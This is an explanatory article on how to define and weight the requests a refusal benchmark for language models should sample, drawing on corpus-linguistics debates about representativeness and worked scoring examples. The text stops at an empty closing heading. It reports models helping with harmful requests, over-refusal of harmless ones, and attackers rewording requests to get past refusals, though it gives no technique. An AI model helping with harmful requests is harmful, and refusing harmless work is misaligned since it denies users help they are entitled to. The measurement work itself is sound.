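# Defining which user requests a refusal benchmark should represent

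## What a refusal benchmark is and what it takes a sample of

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests, with a scoring rule, that testers use to measure how often a language model declines requests that they expect it to decline. Language models are the programs that write the responses in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or cheating someone out of their savings, and testers use the benchmark to check how well that training works.

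Each request in the benchmark is called an item. A tester sends every item to the model, and a grader (a person, or a second model with written instructions) applies the scoring rule to each response. The rule has to define what counts as help. It should count a response that apologises and then supplies what the user asked for, but not one that agrees and then offers nothing usable. The fulfilment rate is the share of items for which the model gives substantial help. A model that does so on 40 items out of 500 has a fulfilment rate of 8 per cent.

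A low compliance rate is good only on requests that a model should decline. A model that declined everything would score zero and be useless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, and testers can measure it on a separate set of harmless requests. The choice of requests in either set largely determines the measured rate.

### One model, two scores

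In an invented example, two sets each contain 100 requests about either weapons or film piracy. Set A has 80 weapons items and 20 piracy items, and Set B has 20 weapons items and 80 piracy items. Within each topic, the items in the two sets are alike. Model X gives substantial help with 5 per cent of weapons requests and 40 per cent of piracy requests. On Set A it therefore helps with 4 weapons items and 8 piracy items, a fulfilment rate of 12 per cent. On Set B the same model helps with 1 weapons item and 32 piracy items, a rate of 33 per cent.

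Now add Model Y, which is worse on weapons and better on piracy.

| | Weapons requests | Piracy requests | Score on Set A | Score on Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 40% | 12% | 33% |
| Model Y | 15% | 20% | 16% | 19% |

On Set A, X looks like the safer model, and on Set B it looks much the worse of the two. The arithmetic behind both columns is a weighted average:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

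Here R is the overall score, each f is the fulfilment rate within one topic, and each w is that topic's share of the score. The shares add up to 1. If w is the share given to weapons, X scores 40 − 35w per cent and Y scores 20 − 5w per cent, so they tie when w is two thirds. A designer who gives weapons more than two thirds of the score will report that X is safer, and one who gives it less will report that Y is safer. Both designers have calculated correctly, but their benchmarks sample different mixes of requests.

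### The vocabulary of sampling

Most of the terms used here come from survey statistics. The target population is all the requests for which the score should hold. It might be, for example, every request that users of a certain chatbot typed in English in 2026 and that the model should have declined. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the designer draws items, such as a chat log or an older benchmark, and the sample is the benchmark itself. The frame seldom matches the population exactly. If the designer has only the chat log for March, a request from November belongs to the population but cannot enter the sample.

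A category is a named, defined part of the target population, which survey statisticians call a stratum. In the example, the categories were weapons and film piracy. Categories are often arranged in levels from broad to fine, such as fraud and, under it, investment fraud. A taxonomy is the set of categories and their arrangement in levels. A category's weight is the share of the overall score that it carries. When the score is a plain average over items, the item counts (80 and 20 in Set A) determine the weights, even if nobody considered what the weights should be.

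Coverage is the extent to which every part of the target population has items in the benchmark. Suppose requests for help with harassment make up a quarter of the population and Set A has none. Even if Set A mirrors the other three quarters perfectly, X's rate for the whole population could lie anywhere between 9 per cent, if X declines all the harassment requests, and 34 per cent, if it helps with all of them. Representativeness is the extent to which results on the items hold for the target population. Good coverage helps make a benchmark representative but does not guarantee it, since a benchmark could have an item for every category and each item could be atypical of its category.

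Populations of requests have boundary cases, which are requests that a written inclusion rule, or careful readers applying it, could either include or exclude.

### Population first, sample size later

Linguists faced the same problem when they began to build corpora, the large collections of text on which they base dictionaries, grammars and language software. Most of them start from the argument in Douglas Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993). *Corpus representativeness and balance*, a textbook unit that reprints the paper's opening section, calls Biber's ideas on the subject generally accepted.

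Biber begins by remarking that any selection of texts is a sample. Somebody who builds a corpus decides which kinds of text to include, how many texts, which particular ones, and how long an extract to take from each. These are all sampling decisions, whether or not the builder notices. A refusal benchmark that three colleagues write in an afternoon is also a sample, taken from whatever came into their heads.

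Biber adds that books on sampling theory put a thorough definition of the target population and the choice of a sampling method ahead of sample size. Researchers typically worry first about size, meaning how many texts to include and how many words to take from each. Sets A and B show why size should come later. If a designer enlarges Set A from 100 items to 100,000 and keeps the same mix, X's rate will settle closer to 12 per cent, but if the population has the mix of Set B, the right answer is still 33 per cent.

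The magazine *Literary Digest*'s opinion polls failed publicly in the 1936 American election, and George Gallup blamed a misplaced focus on sample size, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. Gallup was promoting his own polls at the time, so his diagnosis also helped advertise them, but his statistical point still holds.

Biber considers a sample representative to the degree that it includes the full range of variety in its population. Anyone judging a sample therefore needs a definition of the population first. For Biber, that definition covers the population's boundaries, meaning which texts belong to it and which do not, and its hierarchical organisation, meaning which categories of text it contains and how to define each. If builders define the population only after collecting the texts, or never define it, critics have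 nothing to check the corpus against, and Biber writes that there is "no possible way to evaluate the adequacy or representativeness" of it.

A corpus without a defined population might be excellent, but nobody could tell, including the people who built it.

Biber gives two further reasons for putting the definition first. A builder cannot choose or judge a sampling frame without knowing what it should list. And a sample drawn category by category is almost always more representative than a random draw from the whole, and never less so, but the builder can't draw one until the categories are fixed.

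### The Brown and LOB corpora

Biber's examples are two early corpora. W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera compiled the Brown corpus of American English at Brown University, and the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus, or LOB, followed as its British counterpart. The boundary of each target population takes in all English texts published in 1961, in the United States for Brown and in the United Kingdom for LOB. The hierarchical organisation consists of fifteen main categories, among them press reportage, academic prose and mystery fiction, with finer divisions below them, such as medicine and mathematics under academic prose. Each corpus holds 500 extracts of about 2,000 words, according to ICAME's *The LOB Corpus*, a description from the archive in Bergen that distributes LOB.

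LOB's sampling frames were the subject index of the British National Bibliography for 1960 to 1964, which covered books, and *Willing's Press Guide* for 1961, which covered newspapers and periodicals. Together they came fairly close to a list of the population. For most categories, Brown's frame was the holdings of two libraries, the Brown University Library and the Providence Athenaeum, which stood in for everything that American publishers had printed. A book that neither library had acquired could not enter those parts of the corpus. Biber therefore rates Brown's frame as less representative than LOB's, though he grants that it had clear limits and an itemised list of members. He also accepts that corpus builders must weigh cost against representativeness.

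According to ICAME's *Brown Corpus Manual*, the compilers of Brown first divided the field into categories and used their judgement to decide how many extracts each should have, then selected the extracts at random within each category. Press reportage received 44 of the 500 extracts, a weight of 8.8 per cent, and religion received 17, or 3.4 per cent. LOB kept both of those numbers but changed a few others slightly, such as popular lore, which has 44 extracts in LOB and 48 in Brown.

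Even the random selection involved some judgement, because when a chosen text was unavailable or shorter than 2,000 words, the compilers of the press sections took the next article that suited in style and subject. For that reason, VARIENG's *Sampling techniques*, a guide from a research unit in Helsinki, says the press sections of Brown and LOB are not representative samples in the strict statistical sense. So in this textbook case, the compilers used judgement both to set the weights and to choose texts. A critic can say exactly where they used it, and how much it might matter, because they wrote down what the corpora were meant to represent.

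### The objection that nobody can delimit a language

Printed books from a single year are an unusually convenient population for a linguist to sample. A year before Biber's paper, Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992) argued in *Corpus design criteria* that standard methods of statistical sampling hardly apply to language corpora. Statistics textbooks almost always assume a clearly defined population, but the limits of a language in general can't be drawn rigorously. Even if they could, the population would be so large that a critic could always find some feature the sample doesn't represent adequately. There is also no obvious unit to sample. Words, sentences and whole texts are all possible, and each choice yields a different population.

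Following an earlier statistics textbook by Woods, Fletcher and Hughes, they propose that linguists accept the results of a study as though the sampling had been correct in theory, while trying to foresee objections. Users of a corpus should ask how its builders obtained the sample and whether that is likely to have affected the conclusions. They also call it short-sighted to wait for a scientifically balanced corpus before using any corpus at all, in a passage that another textbook unit, *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, endorses.

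It is unclear how far this conflicts with Biber, because a population can be defined even when its members can't be listed. "Every telephone call in English that someone made in Britain in 1961" has fairly clear limits, but no one could ever list the calls. Biber concedes that a sampling frame is hard to find for speech, because no catalogue of conversations exists and speakers are always adding new ones. He still wants the population defined, since without a definition nobody could evaluate the recordings a corpus builder manages to get. Atkins and colleagues allow that the problem shrinks as the language becomes more specialised. Their pessimism is about general English, which is much broader than a collection of requests that a model ought to decline.

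The phrase "as though" becomes risky as soon as somebody reports a margin of error. A score of 12 per cent on 100 items has a conventional 95 per cent margin of roughly 6 points either way. That margin covers chance variation in which items are drawn from the frame, but not the error from a frame with the wrong mix, which was 21 points in the example above. A benchmark designer who follows the practical advice of Atkins, Clear and Ostler may proceed, but must also say how the sample was obtained.

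### What carries over to user requests

Many of corpus linguists' methods for describing texts also work well for requests. A request has an author, an addressee and usually a purpose, so a designer can describe a population of requests by who writes them, to which system and why, much as a corpus builder describes texts by author, audience and type of publication.

One of the corpus builder's headaches largely goes away. Atkins and colleagues point out that a language looks different according to whether one samples what people write and say or what they read and hear, because a few journalists reach millions of readers while most people's words reach hardly anyone. A request to a chatbot has one author and, as a rule, one addressee. Counting requests as people send them and counting them as models receive them come to the same thing. (Counting requests and counting users do not. A handful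 of very busy users can fill much of a log.)

The sampling unit is still undefined, which is something of a problem. A single message seems the natural unit, since an item is by definition one request, but a message such as "and how much of it would I need?" is unclear without the conversation before it. Designers who sample messages will again have a different population from those who sample conversations.

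Refusal benchmarks have no equivalent of the British National Bibliography, because no catalogue lists all the requests that people make of language models. Most requests are private and new ones arrive by the minute, so they resemble Biber's conversations far more than his books. Corpus linguists can sometimes work with a complete population. For an experiment on sampling methods in *Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness*, Gray, Egbert and Biber chose the English Wikipedia because anyone can download all of it, some 5.3 million articles at the time, and compare a sample directly with the population. A company that keeps full logs of its own chatbot can make a similar comparison for that chatbot. An outside auditor cannot, and neither can the company when it makes claims about other people's products or next year's users.

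Sorting requests into categories is also harder than sorting books. Corpus builders prefer to classify texts by "external criteria", meaning facts about a text's situation that they can establish without reading it. The compilers of LOB could take a book's subject from the bibliography, where a librarian had already classified it. A request comes with no such label, so someone has to read it to classify it. The author's purpose is even harder to determine, because a pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning can type the same question.

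The reason for preferring external criteria applies fully to refusal benchmarks. *Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls it circular to choose texts by their distribution of words or grammatical features, because the corpus is meant to reveal that distribution. A refusal benchmark is meant to reveal how a model responds. Keeping only the requests that some model fulfilled raises the compliance rate before the test begins, and keeping only those that every model declined lowers it. A designer can fairly choose requests by topic, but if they are chosen by the responses they get, the score doesn't represent anything beyond the selection.

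The definition of Brown and LOB also specifies that the texts were printed in 1961, which let later teams build matching corpora for other decades. The same textbook unit quotes the linguist Susan Hunston's warning that a corpus without regular updates rapidly becomes unrepresentative. Requests to chatbots probably change faster than printed English did, so the definition of a population of requests is incomplete without a date.

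### Judging a sample against a stated goal

Almost thirty years after his paper, Biber returned to the subject with two colleagues in the book *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (Egbert, Biber and Gray, 2022). The main change is that the research goal now comes first. According to *Corpus Representativeness*, the chapter that sets out their framework, nobody can design a corpus to be representative, or judge whether it is, without a specific goal. To set the goal, the researcher names a domain of language use and a linguistic feature to measure in it. Domain considerations concern which texts the corpus should include, given the kinds of text in the domain. Distribution considerations concern how many texts it needs, given how much the feature varies from text to text. Representativeness is a matter of degree, and a corpus has it only in certain respects and for certain purposes.

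The definition has also changed. In 1993, Biber's test was whether the sample included the full range of variability in the population. In *Introduction* (2022), the opening chapter of the book, the test is whether the corpus permits accurate and meaningful generalisations about patterns typical of the domain. In refusal-benchmark terms, the older definition comes close to coverage and the newer one to representativeness proper. The distinction is worth keeping because a designer can check coverage using only the items and a taxonomy, but whether a generalisation is true also depends on how models behave on untested requests.

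*Domain Considerations* (2022) lays out three steps for the domain side of the work. The builder first describes the domain as fully as possible, including its boundaries and internal categories. The builder then specifies the operational domain, which is the set of texts available for sampling, and uses an itemised list of them as the frame. The builder draws the sample last. For judging an existing corpus, *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (2022) turns these steps into two comparisons, of the operational domain with the full domain and of the corpus with the operational domain.

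A hypothetical case shows why the two comparisons should be kept separate. A bank wants to know how often its customer-service assistant would help with fraud. An auditor finds a refusal benchmark with fraud items drawn at random from a large log of a general-purpose chatbot. The second comparison comes out very well, because a random draw represents the log about as faithfully as a sample can. The first comes out badly, because the people who write to a general chatbot about fraud differ from those who write to their bank, and they ask for different things. An auditor who checked only whether the sampling was sound would wrongly approve the benchmark for the bank, although it might be suitable for a study of the general chatbot.

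In a review of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, Davies (2023) called the book disappointing compared with its authors' other work and said it contained factual errors about several corpora. Davies built those corpora himself, so he has inside knowledge of them and a stake in how they are described. Errors about particular corpora would not undermine the idea that one must judge a sample against a goal.

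### What people mean by "representative"

That idea is needed partly because the word "representative" has no settled meaning. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) surveyed earlier usage in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, found little consensus in either statistics or corpus linguistics, and listed ten conceptions. Some are hardly definitions. One amounts to general acclaim for the data, and another is the view that a representative corpus is never possible. Four of the ten matter most for refusal benchmarks, and they would lead a designer to different choices.

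The oldest statistical sense of "representative" is perhaps the miniature. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, he promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. He later compared sample and population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents throughout. Chasalow and Levy, who recount this history, add that no miniature can be faithful in every respect, so somebody must choose the respects. A refusal benchmark that was representative in this sense would have the same mix of topics as real traffic, and so could easily miss topics that are rare but dangerous. If one harmful request in 10,000 concerns a certain topic, about 95 per cent of random 500-item benchmarks will contain no request on it.

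A designer who takes "representative" to mean covering the population's variety will include items on rare topics. The plain average over items then no longer estimates the rate in real traffic, because rare topics count for far more than their share. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting the results. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. Under that definition, a sample can be as uneven as its designer wants, provided the designer knows each unit's chance of selection and uses those chances to set the weights.

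"Representative" can also mean typical, but this sense requires caution. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's best-selling 1929 study of an American town. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly because few of its people were black or foreign-born, which they themselves called unusual for an industrial city, and they left its black residents out of their results. To a considerable degree, their choice of a typical town reflected what they preferred to study. Someone writing typical harmful requests runs a similar risk. They are likely to write what they imagine a wrongdoer would type, in their own language and based on their own idea of wrongdoing.

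The remaining sense, good enough for a particular purpose, is the easiest to meet and often the most honest to claim. A developer who only wants to know whether this week's version of a model refuses less than last week's may do well with items that don't match any real user traffic. But the claim is meaningful only if the purpose is stated with it, and other people who use the benchmark tend to lose track of that purpose.

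Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely stand alone. Epidemiologists have reached much the same view. In *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022) argue that calling a sample representative is meaningless without naming the population, and ambiguous even then. A result may generalise in estimate, meaning that the number itself holds for the population within a margin of error, or only in interpretation, meaning that the number would differ but the broad conclusion would stand. In their clearest example of the second, a study of an antiviral drug in mice with human lung tissue, the finding that the drug works may well extend to people, but the size of the effect will not.

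Changing the mix of requests can reverse the ranking of models as well as change their refusal rates, as it did with sets A and B. Results within strata are more useful than the ranking because, as Rudolph and colleagues explain, they can carry over to a population with a different mix if the strata capture everything that affects the outcome. If only topic matters, X's rates of 5 per cent on weapons and 40 per cent on piracy hold for any mixture of the two. A reader who knows those rates and the new mix can then work out the total, which is impossible from the overall figure of 12 per cent alone. If the language or phrasing of a request also affects the rate, the figures for each topic may be wrong for the new mix.

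## Deciding what the score should stand for

A designer's first decision is what claim the score should support. The claim "In June, the assistant helped with 4 per cent of the harmful requests that its users typed" requires knowing what those users ask for. By contrast, "On these 500 requests, the new version helped less often than the old one" could be true even if no user had ever typed any of the 500.

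In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, Martinez (2026) separates three aims that a set of prompts can serve. The paper is about how companies measure the visibility of a website or brand in the answers of AI search engines, which they do by sending an engine many prompts and counting the citations. The distinction applies almost unchanged to refusal benchmarks.

A usage estimate is meant to show how often a model helps with harmful requests in actual use. A hazard panel (Martinez calls it a "strategic panel") covers a chosen set of dangers and weights each by its importance. A controlled comparison tests several models, or several versions of one model, on one fixed set of cases to see which does better.

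Martinez insists that panels and controlled comparisons mislead only when someone presents them as usage estimates. One way to tell the aims apart is by how a critic could attack the weights. In a usage estimate, the weights are factual claims that a critic can disprove by counting the traffic. In a hazard panel, the weights may be unwise, but no count can refute them, because changing them changes what the designer set out to measure.

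### Two models and one disputed weight

Whatever the aim, the overall score is the weighted average from the previous section, R = Σ wₖfₖ. As an example, we can compare two invented models on harmful requests divided into common and rare categories. Model A helps with 2 per cent of requests in the common categories and 40 per cent in the rare ones. Model B helps with 10 per cent in both.

| | Common categories | Rare categories | Score, 5% weight on rare | Score, 21% weight on rare | Score, 50% weight on rare |
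|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | about 10% | 21% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If w is the weight on the rare categories, A scores 2 + 38w per cent and B scores 10 per cent at any weight. They tie when w is 8/38, or about 21 per cent.

Suppose the rare categories make up 5 per cent of harmful traffic. A would then help with harmful requests less than half as often as B, so an operator who cares about how often the product does this should prefer A. An official who worries mainly about the rare categories, perhaps because they include the weapons requests, should prefer B.

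If one model is better in every category, no choice of non-negative weights can reverse the order. The difference between two models' scores is a weighted sum of the differences between their rates in each category, so if all of those differences favour one model, the total does too. The first thing to check in a table of results is therefore whether each model does better than the other in at least one category. If not, the choice of weights affects only the size of the gap between their scores.

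Even a model that leads in every category may trail in some subcategory, because a category's rate is an average over the kinds of request in it. A reader who cares about that subcategory could still reverse the order. And if each category has only ten items, a lead of one item may be luck.

Martinez also shows the effect of weighting on published figures, though for search summaries rather than refusals. In three sets of search queries, Google's AI-written summaries appeared for 17.4, 51.5 and 94.6 per cent of queries. The overall rate was 39.7 per cent when the set with the lowest rate had a weight of 60 per cent and the other two had 20 per cent each. It rose to 70.5 per cent when the set with the highest rate had the 60 per cent weight instead. Martinez says he deliberately included the sets with the lowest and highest rates, so the gap does not indicate what a typical benchmark would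 show.

### Weights from frequency

For a usage estimate, each category's weight should be its share of the harmful requests that users send. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends a similar approach, multiplying the share of requests in a category that a model does not refuse by how common that category is in real use.

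Their illustration combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with request frequencies from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of requests for hateful content and 2.2 per cent of self-harm requests, a ratio of about two. Requests for hateful content were also nearly three times as common in the log, at 14 in every 10,000 queries against 5. Multiplying each failure rate by its request frequency gives about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 1 for self-harm, a ratio of about six.

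These products are rates per query of any kind, including harmless ones. To get a share of harmful requests, a designer has to divide by the combined frequency of the harmful categories, so that the weights add to 1. With only these two categories, the weights would be 26 per cent for self-harm and 74 per cent for hateful content, and the score would be 4.2 per cent. Equal weights would give about 3.6 per cent.

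Even with correct weights, the method can be inaccurate because the frequencies come from real conversations, while the refusal rates come from items written or selected for a benchmark. Those items may be blunter or more extreme than what users type on the same topic. "Self-harm" must also have the same definition in both sources, which can't be assumed when different teams drew up the categories.

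### Weights from severity

A hazard panel needs a weight for each category, and designers have found these weights hard to justify. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis. It is often unclear whether going from level 1 to level 2 adds as much harm as going from level 4 to level 5.

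A more careful approach appears in the same paper's proof-of-concept benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. Yu and colleagues started from the four action levels of an existing clinical assessment and, with experts' help, converted them to severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One scenario at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest level. That ratio is debatable, but the paper reports the severity values, so readers who prefer a ratio of 5 or 50 can recalculate the score.

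A designer can also combine severity with frequency by multiplying the two and rescaling the products to add up to 1. In the example of models A and B, suppose that the rare requests are 5 per cent of harmful traffic and that each is ten times as serious as a common one. The weight on the rare categories then rises from 5 to about 34 per cent, A scores about 15 per cent, and B becomes the safer model. The two models tie when a rare request is about five times as serious as a common one. People who disagree about A and B can therefore discuss whether helping with a rare request is more or less than five times as bad as helping with a common one, which is still a hard question but much clearer than which model is "safer overall".

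Money is one possible common unit for severity. Yu and colleagues estimate a platform's yearly legal exposure from copyright requests by multiplying five factors: an older model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6 per cent), the share of queries that are relevant attacks (about 1 per cent), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2 per cent), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about $31,600. The product is roughly $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten. They offer this only as an illustration, and it is probably too high, because the 1 per cent covers attempts to get around refusals on every subject, not just copyright. A pessimistic figure for damages multiplies the result by a hundred or more, so the severity estimate can easily affect it more than anything the benchmark measured.

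### Equal weights

Designers who don't want to defend particular weights usually give every category the same number of items and report a plain average. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) does this with 44 categories of ten requests each, so each category makes up about 2.3 per cent of the score.

Xie and colleagues sorted the items of ten earlier datasets into their own categories and found them heavily concentrated on topics such as fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. Fraud had more than three times as many items as self-harm. They set out to capture the risks equally because, they argue, a failure in a neglected category can have consequences as severe as one in a popular category.

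Taking a plain average across the 44 categories is itself a severity judgement, and it fits some categories better than others. A model that gives legal advice loses as much as one that gives instructions for self-harm. Xie and colleagues note that some developers may be content to let their models help with categories such as legal advice and political campaigning. They suggest that users of the benchmark can drop the categories they consider permissible. That helps, provided that people who quote the score also say which categories they dropped.

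With equal weights, how much a topic counts also depends on how the designer divides the categories. If Xie and colleagues had split fraud into tax fraud and investment fraud, with ten items each, the weight on fraud would have nearly doubled, from 1/44 to 2/45, without anyone deciding that fraud mattered more.

None of this invalidates a controlled comparison, which only requires the weights to stay the same from model to model. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate. But as Martinez points out, they can't substitute for frequencies that nobody has measured, however convenient a simple average is.

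### The dispute over proportional sampling

Corpus linguists have argued for decades about whether a sample should follow frequency or importance. A proportional sample gives each category the same share it has in the population. The builder of a stratified sample draws from each category separately and can choose how much to take from each, proportionally or not.

In his 1993 paper, Biber argued against sampling a language in proportion to what people produce. By his figures, such a sample would be about 90 per cent conversation, and we already know that conversations resemble one another. Linguists want to study the other 10 per cent, where most of the variety is. He added that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have far more influence than their frequency suggests, and that a proportional sample doesn't reflect this influence.

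In the conference paper *Corpus Linguistics*, Váradi objected that Biber's proposal gave no way to measure importance and so let subjective judgement into data that linguists present as objective evidence. He argued that once judgement has set the proportions, careful random selection within each category is beside the point, and he compared it to searching for a lost key where the light is. He also thought it unfair to blame proportional sampling for failing at something it was never meant to do, and he objected to giving "representative" a new meaning when statisticians and the public already had one.

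Váradi admits a difficulty with his own position. Humorous writing makes up 9 of the 500 extracts in the Brown corpus, or 1.8 per cent. Defending that figure as proportional would mean showing that 1.8 per cent of everything Americans wrote that year was humour. Nobody knows the true share, and finding it would itself require a sample of all that writing. Váradi proposes sampling people instead, because a census records their age, sex and schooling. The compilers of the British National Corpus did this for part of their spoken material, which came from 124 adults who recorded their own conversations for up to a week. They collected the rest by type of occasion, because recordings of ordinary people would have contained almost no lectures, legal proceedings or broadcast interviews.

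How to make a corpus representative was still an open question when Geoffrey Leech returned to it in *New resources, or just better old ones?: The Holy Grail of representativeness* (2007). In the collection *Corpora and Representativeness*, Raineri and Debras (2019) report that the contributors who took a side preferred to sample what people produce rather than what reaches a large audience, partly because this keeps a few individuals from dominating the corpus.

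For refusal benchmarks, the two sides mostly have different aims in mind. Váradi is right about usage estimates, because a claim about how often an assistant helps with harmful requests in use can't replace the frequencies with a view about importance. Biber's position suits hazard panels, where the rare categories may be the reason for having the benchmark. Váradi's objection that importance has no measure still applies to panels, though less strongly than it did to culture, because a designer can take severity levels from medicine or law. By Yu and colleagues' count, few have done so. A benchmark used only for a controlled comparison doesn't have to sample requests by either frequency or importance.

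Weighting the results, as Neyman's definition allows, also removes much of the conflict. If a benchmark has equal numbers of rare and common requests, the designer can weight the same results at 5 and 95 per cent to get a usage estimate, or at 50 per cent each to get a panel score. The proportions affect how the score is computed, but they need not determine how many items each category gets.

Váradi's circularity problem, that one needs a sample to know how to sample, is also less serious for requests than for a language. A company with complete logs can estimate the proportions by reading a random sample, then collect more items where it needs them. The estimates will be rough for rare topics. If one conversation in 10,000 is about a topic, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about ten on that topic, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 5 and 18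 per 100,000.

### Reporting a range of weights

When nobody can settle the weights, Martinez recommends reporting every score that defensible weights produce. This is easy with two groups of categories. If the rare categories plausibly make up between 2 and 10 per cent of harmful traffic, Model A scores between 2.8 and 5.8 per cent and is better than B throughout. If the range is 10 to 30 per cent, A scores between 5.8 and 13.4 per cent, and either model could be better. If the designer also reports that the ranking changes at 21 per cent, readers can use their own estimate of the share to decide which model is better.

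With more categories, the designer sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To find the highest possible score, start every weight at its lower limit and hand out what is left to the category with the highest fulfilment rate until it reaches its upper limit, then to the category with the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 100 per cent. For the lowest score, begin with the lowest rate instead. Here is an invented example with three categories:

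| | Fulfilment rate | Limits on the weight | Weights for the highest score | Weights for the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2% | 40–70% | 45% | 70% |
| Harassment | 5% | 20–40% | 40% | 28% |
| Weapons | 40% | 2–15% | 15% | 2% |
| Overall score | | | 8.9% | 3.6% |

A comparison of two models must use the same weights for both. The previous section's Model X scored 40 − 35w per cent and its Model Y scored 20 − 5w per cent, where w was the weight on weapons. If w may lie between 0.4 and 0.8, X ranges from 12 to 26 per cent and Y from 16 to 18. Under a shared weight, X is between 4 points better and 8 points worse than Y. Subtracting the extremes of the two ranges gives a wider spread, from 6 points better to 10 points worse, because it compares one model's score at a weight of 0.4 with the other's at 0.8. The same procedure for handing out weight works here if the designer applies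 it to the differences between the two models' rates.

Martinez says the designer has to justify the limits before seeing the results, since otherwise choosing the limits becomes another way to pick a winner. Martinez also notes that the range shows only the effect of the weights, so it isn't a margin of error and doesn't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of items.

He also distinguishes two readings of such a range, and a report should make clear which applies. The weights may be unknown frequencies, in which case there is one true value and better data would narrow the range. They may instead be competing priorities, and then no data will narrow it because each point in the range is the right answer for somebody.

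### Who is asking

The sentence also has to specify who sends the requests. The average case is someone who presumably asks for something harmful in plain words and, if the model declines, gives up or tries once or twice more. The worst case is a determined attacker who rewords the request until something works. Xie and colleagues provide material relevant to both. Their 440 basic requests are plain instructions, and they add 20 variations on each, 8,800 in all, which include slang, misspellings, other languages and persuasive framing.

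An average over items suits the average case but can badly understate the worst case. For an attacker, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a model helps with 2 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice, a model that declines one wording is more likely to decline a similar one, so the real figure could be much lower.

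A worst-case claim therefore has to specify how much effort the attacker makes. Martinez points out that anyone who optimises a prompt's wording and then reports the score has measured the system together with the optimisation procedure. If testers spend a week attacking one model and an afternoon attacking another, the comparison partly measures the difference in time spent.

The choice of user also affects how requests should be weighted. How often requests appear in ordinary traffic is a reasonable weight for ordinary misusers. But determined attackers choose their subject, and their next choice is hard to predict from logs in which they are a tiny minority. Weighting by severity usually makes more sense for these attackers.

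### Which product, and when

Companies usually add standing instructions to the models they offer, and often filters that block some requests or responses, so the same model can have different fulfilment rates in two products. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact instructions, the access point and the date of every test. If a developer tests the model without added instructions or filters, the score applies to that setup, and customers of a product with filters may see a lower rate.

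Naming the product also raises the question of whether the claim is about a rate or a total. In their mental-health benchmark, which grades the quality of responses and not refusals, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5 per cent of scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet they estimate the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the gap comes from the number of users, since they assume about 46,200 such interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. On these rounded figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated harm per interaction is lower than Claude Sonnet 5's. A public-health agency might reasonably want the total, but a parent choosing between the two products needs the rate.

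The period matters because both the model and the requests change. Suppose that Model A's product scores 3.9 per cent in March, when the rare categories make up 5 per cent of harmful requests. By September, the model helps with only 1 per cent of common requests and 30 per cent of rare ones, but the rare categories have grown to 15 per cent of harmful requests. The score rises to 5.35 per cent because of this growth, even though the model has improved in every category.

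Martinez gives a formula that separates the two effects. Applying the new rates to the old mix first gives 2.45 per cent, so the better model accounts for a fall of 1.45 points. Moving from the old mix to the new one then adds 2.9 points. Taking the steps in the other order gives a different split, so the report has to state the order. Someone estimating usage should publish the September figure of 5.35 per cent, because that is what happened, but the March mix should be kept when judging the developer's work.

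### Tests from a product's own traffic

A developer with logs can draw both the items and their weights from the traffic that the score is meant to represent. Logs can be the ideal source for a usage estimate, but that depends on how the developer picks the items.

Suppose that a log contains 10,000 harmful requests and that the current version of a model helped with 400 of them, or 4 per cent. A random sample of the 10,000 can be used to estimate this rate for that product and period. But the developer may prefer to keep only the 400 failures, because a test that the model nearly always passes is not much use for guiding improvements. The current version's failure rate on this set is 100 per cent by construction. If the next version also helps with 400 of the 10,000 requests, but only 200 of them are the same as before, its failure rate on the set is 50 per cent. A reader would think that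 the developer had halved the problem, although users would get harmful help as often as before.

When a developer says a test is based on production data, readers still need to know whether the items are typical of the traffic or were selected for difficulty. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. That is sensible for a set of easy requests, but it would be wrong for the 400 difficult ones, because their failure rate of 50 per cent is far above the true rate of 4 per cent.

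The developer can still use difficult cases in a usage estimate by treating them as a category. In the example, they make up 4 per cent of the harmful requests, and the new version helps with half of them. A random sample of the other 9,600 would show that it helps with about 2.1 per cent of those. Weighting the two rates by 4 and 96 per cent brings the score back to 4 per cent.

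## Deciding which requests are in and which are out

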